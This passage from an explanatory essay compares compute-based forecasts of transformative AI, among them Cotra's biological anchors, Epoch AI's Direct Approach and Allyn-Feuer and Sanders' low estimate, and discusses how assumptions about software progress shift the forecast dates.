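| 10⁴⁷ | Animal brains, with an allowance for evolution's luck | 14% | 18% |
| 10⁶⁰ | Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 9% | 10% |

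Even the implausibly high limit in the last row only halves Erdil's answer. Changing the lower end of the range has a similarly small effect, and 10²⁶ was probably too low anyway, since Grok 4 used five times that much a few months later.

The assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely matters much more. If the range runs from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ and the probability of each factor of ten rises steadily from zero at the bottom, because evolution's search was hard to improve on, the chance by 2030 is 4%. If the probability instead falls steadily to zero at the top, the chance is 36%. If every extra FLOP, rather than every factor of ten, is equally likely to succeed, the chance is about one in a trillion. Counting in factors of ten is the sensible choice when even the rough size of a number is unknown, but no data support it here, so the 20% mainly reflects how little anyone knows about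 the search.

### From Kurzweil to Cotra

Forecasters used the brain as a yardstick long before Erdil. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. That date still looks plausible, but his calculation includes only the computation needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to train one or the research needed to learn how.

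Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, included training. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her main estimates use this formula:

**training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per lesson × number of lessons**

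She assumed that the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain. The number of lessons grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, which she put at around 3 × 10¹⁴. The length of a lesson is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a company. She was most uncertain about the length, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long lessons.

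She added three estimates taken more directly from biology. The table gives the median of each, assuming the software of 2020.

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, lessons of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, lessons of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
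| Brain-sized network, lessons of around a year | 10³⁸ |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime estimate starts from the same 10²⁴ FLOP as Erdil's. Cotra multiplied it by a thousand, partly because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She raised the figure again because, if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built such a system already.

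For evolution, she assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a nematode-like nervous system that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave a 10% chance that even this would not be enough.

Cotra then weighted the estimates and compared the result with forecasts of spending, chip prices and software progress. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that the lifetime anchor got a weight of only 5%. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the resulting median date as about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

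### How software progress moved Cotra's date

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judges that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, mostly because she underestimated software progress. She assumed about 30% a year, while Alexander gives the actual rate as 200%, or 3× a year. Compute also grew somewhat faster than she expected. Together, these made effective compute grow 10.7× a year instead of 3.6×.

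Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months, or growth of about 1.7× a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark, but only indirectly on a kind of system that nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model.

A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to the goal as about twelve factors of ten. The table gives the years needed to cover that distance at different constant rates. The 2.8× column is Cotra's 3.6× divided by her 1.3× for software.

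| Software progress per year | Compute grows 2.8× a year | Compute grows 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 21 years | 18 years |
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown) | 18 years | 15 years |
| 3× (Alexander's figure) | 13 years | 12 years |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 8 years | 8 years |

Correcting the software rate alone brings the date forward by eight years, more than twice as much as correcting the compute rate. If Cotra had kept Hernandez and Brown's figure, she would have avoided a little under half of the software error. All of these dates are earlier than her median because the calculation assumes growth never slows. In a fuller recalculation that Alexander cites, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a later version of the model and got 2030.

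The choice of anchor mattered more than Alexander allows when he also argues that the extreme anchors cancel out. The brain-sized estimates with the shortest and longest lessons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take almost 13 years to cover at the growth rate Cotra expected and 7 at the rate that occurred. Cotra later changed more than the growth rates. By 2022 she gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. The summary of Cotra's update lists a lower bar for transformative AI and the possibility of training on short tasks among her main reasons.

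### Whether the anchors measure anything

A LessWrong post, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026), objects that averaging estimates helps only when the method behind them is sound. It gives the example of an economist whose growth forecast looks sensible only because a small chance of the Second Coming balances a small chance of alien visitors. The post treats the nematodes as a sign of the same problem, because their computation had no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

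Including nematodes matters little if the 10⁴¹ figure is an upper limit, since leaving them out would only lower it. But Cotra also gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight as an estimate of how much compute might actually be needed, and the objection to including nematodes is fair when the figure is used that way.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a deeper problem. Cotra estimated how far AI software lagged behind the brain by comparing human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet she treated the answer as a measurement of 2020 software and subtracted later progress from it. At 3× a year, twenty years of software progress is a factor of 3.5 billion,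 so the comparisons leave the starting point uncertain by more than nine orders of magnitude.

### A bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates how much compute a language model would need to write scientific papers that a human judge cannot distinguish from an expert's. Epoch AI tried to make this estimate without relying on biology.

The scaling-law estimate starts from the floor towards which a model's error falls. At that floor, the model predicts human text as well as anything could, so even an ideal judge couldn't tell its writing from a person's. Above the floor, each token gives the judge evidence equal, on average, to the model's remaining error. If that error is 0.006, a judge who wants odds of ten to one needs ln 10 / 0.006, or about 380 tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that a person needs 53 times as many, or about 20,000 tokens, the length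 of between three and four typical papers.

With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, the cheapest training run that reaches each level is:

| Tokens a human judge needs | Error above the floor | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 20,000 | 0.006 | 6 × 10³³ |
| 222,000 | 0.0006 | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval for how many tokens a judge should need before AI counts as transformative. Error falls so slowly with compute that making a model ten times harder to detect takes about three million times as much compute. A modest disagreement about the test therefore changes the compute estimate by 13 orders of magnitude, almost as much as the difference between one human lifetime and all of evolution.

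Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because automating good reasoning may take less compute than imitating human text this closely. It therefore shifted the whole distribution downwards, turning a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP into about 10³². Combined with trends in spending, chips and software, this gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, but also a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2084 or not at all. Epoch AI did not present these numbers as its overall view. The scaling law came from models trained on internet text, and a paper can be convincing even if its experiment is wrong.

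### A pessimistic calculation

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, also start from the brain but arrive at a probability of 0.4%. Their threshold is high, requiring AI to do almost all valuable work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour. They multiply ten probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. They give 60% to finding the algorithms, 40% to training AI faster than people learn, 16% to low enough running costs, 60% to good robots and 46% to building enough chips and power plants. The other five are the chances of avoiding delays from regulation, war and other causes.

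The 16% depends on their estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. By that estimate, the chips of 2023 are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect chips to improve only about a hundredfold, so AI would have to manage with a thousandth of the brain's computation. They are 80% confident that AI requires between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much as the brain. Spreading that 80% evenly over the eight factors of ten in this range, and splitting the rest equally between the two tails, gives a 20% chance that a thousandth is enough, close to their 16%.

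With Erdil's figure for the brain, the hardware gap disappears, and the same calculation gives about 70%. The overall probability stays below 2%, because their other nine steps multiply to 2.5%. If we keep only the steps relevant to cognitive work, which are algorithms, learning and running costs, changing this one disputed figure raises the probability from 4% to 17%. Most of their pessimism comes from the steps on robots, factories and politics.

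### The missing algorithm

The obvious objection to all these methods is that matching the brain's computation does not provide its algorithm. Frontier training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023, and Grok 4 used about as much compute as a human brain would in 500 lifetimes. AI would have matched people years ago if compute had been the only thing missing.

This doesn't undermine Erdil's argument, because he treats the algorithm as the missing part, but it does count against Cotra's lifetime anchor. Five years of software progress at 3× a year is a factor of 243, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 software, ten times the median for that anchor. At 10× a year, it was equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, which also exceeds the median for a brain-sized network with short lessons. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, so anyone who still uses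 the anchors should give more weight to the higher ones.

Defenders reply that compute and know-how can partly replace each other. Alexander's 2022 review of Cotra's report gives the example of Go, which a computer could play perfectly without any insight by searching every possible game, if it had vastly more computing power than exists. Compute can therefore replace know-how in principle, but the amount required can be far out of reach. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to make up for missing know-how in general AI.

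A training run may also be the wrong comparison for evolution. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, at most one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's connections, so it cannot specify each one. An earlier Epoch AI article concludes that evolution searched for a way to build and train a brain, while the learning happens within each lifetime. On that view, evolution should be compared with the whole field's experiments, as Erdil does.

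Researchers should be able to search more efficiently than evolution did, because they can choose their experiments and measure the results precisely. Cotra calculates that AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, used less computation than a single second of evolution. However, evolution had an entire planet as its learning environment. We could also only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, however unlikely that was. Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate that correcting for this luck could increase the computation required by a factor of up to a million. The computation evolution used is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit on what researchers would need.

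### Bounds on the distance

These methods put only wide bounds on the distance to general AI. Cotra's medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the Direct Approach covers almost the same range without using the brain. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended her report as a way to set such bounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that compute is probably not the only obstacle, and that suitable training data for some crucial tasks may be extremely hard to get. He still used the report to argue for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

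Forecasters who want a more exact date now use other evidence to estimate how far away general AI capability is. The AI Futures Project also measured progress in effective compute, but its original model estimated the amount required from METR's time horizons, which brings back the problem of extrapolating from present abilities.

Fast growth makes even such wide bounds useful. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and software improves 3×, effective compute will grow by thirteen orders of magnitude in 11 years. But spending cannot grow fast enough for that long. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, and at 3.5× a year the cost would reach 1% of that year's world output in about 2031. If spending then stopped growing while chips and software kept improving, effective compute would pass Cotra's figure for evolution around 2039, or around 2044 if software progress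 slowed to the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured. If general AI still did not exist by then, a shortage of compute would be an unlikely explanation.
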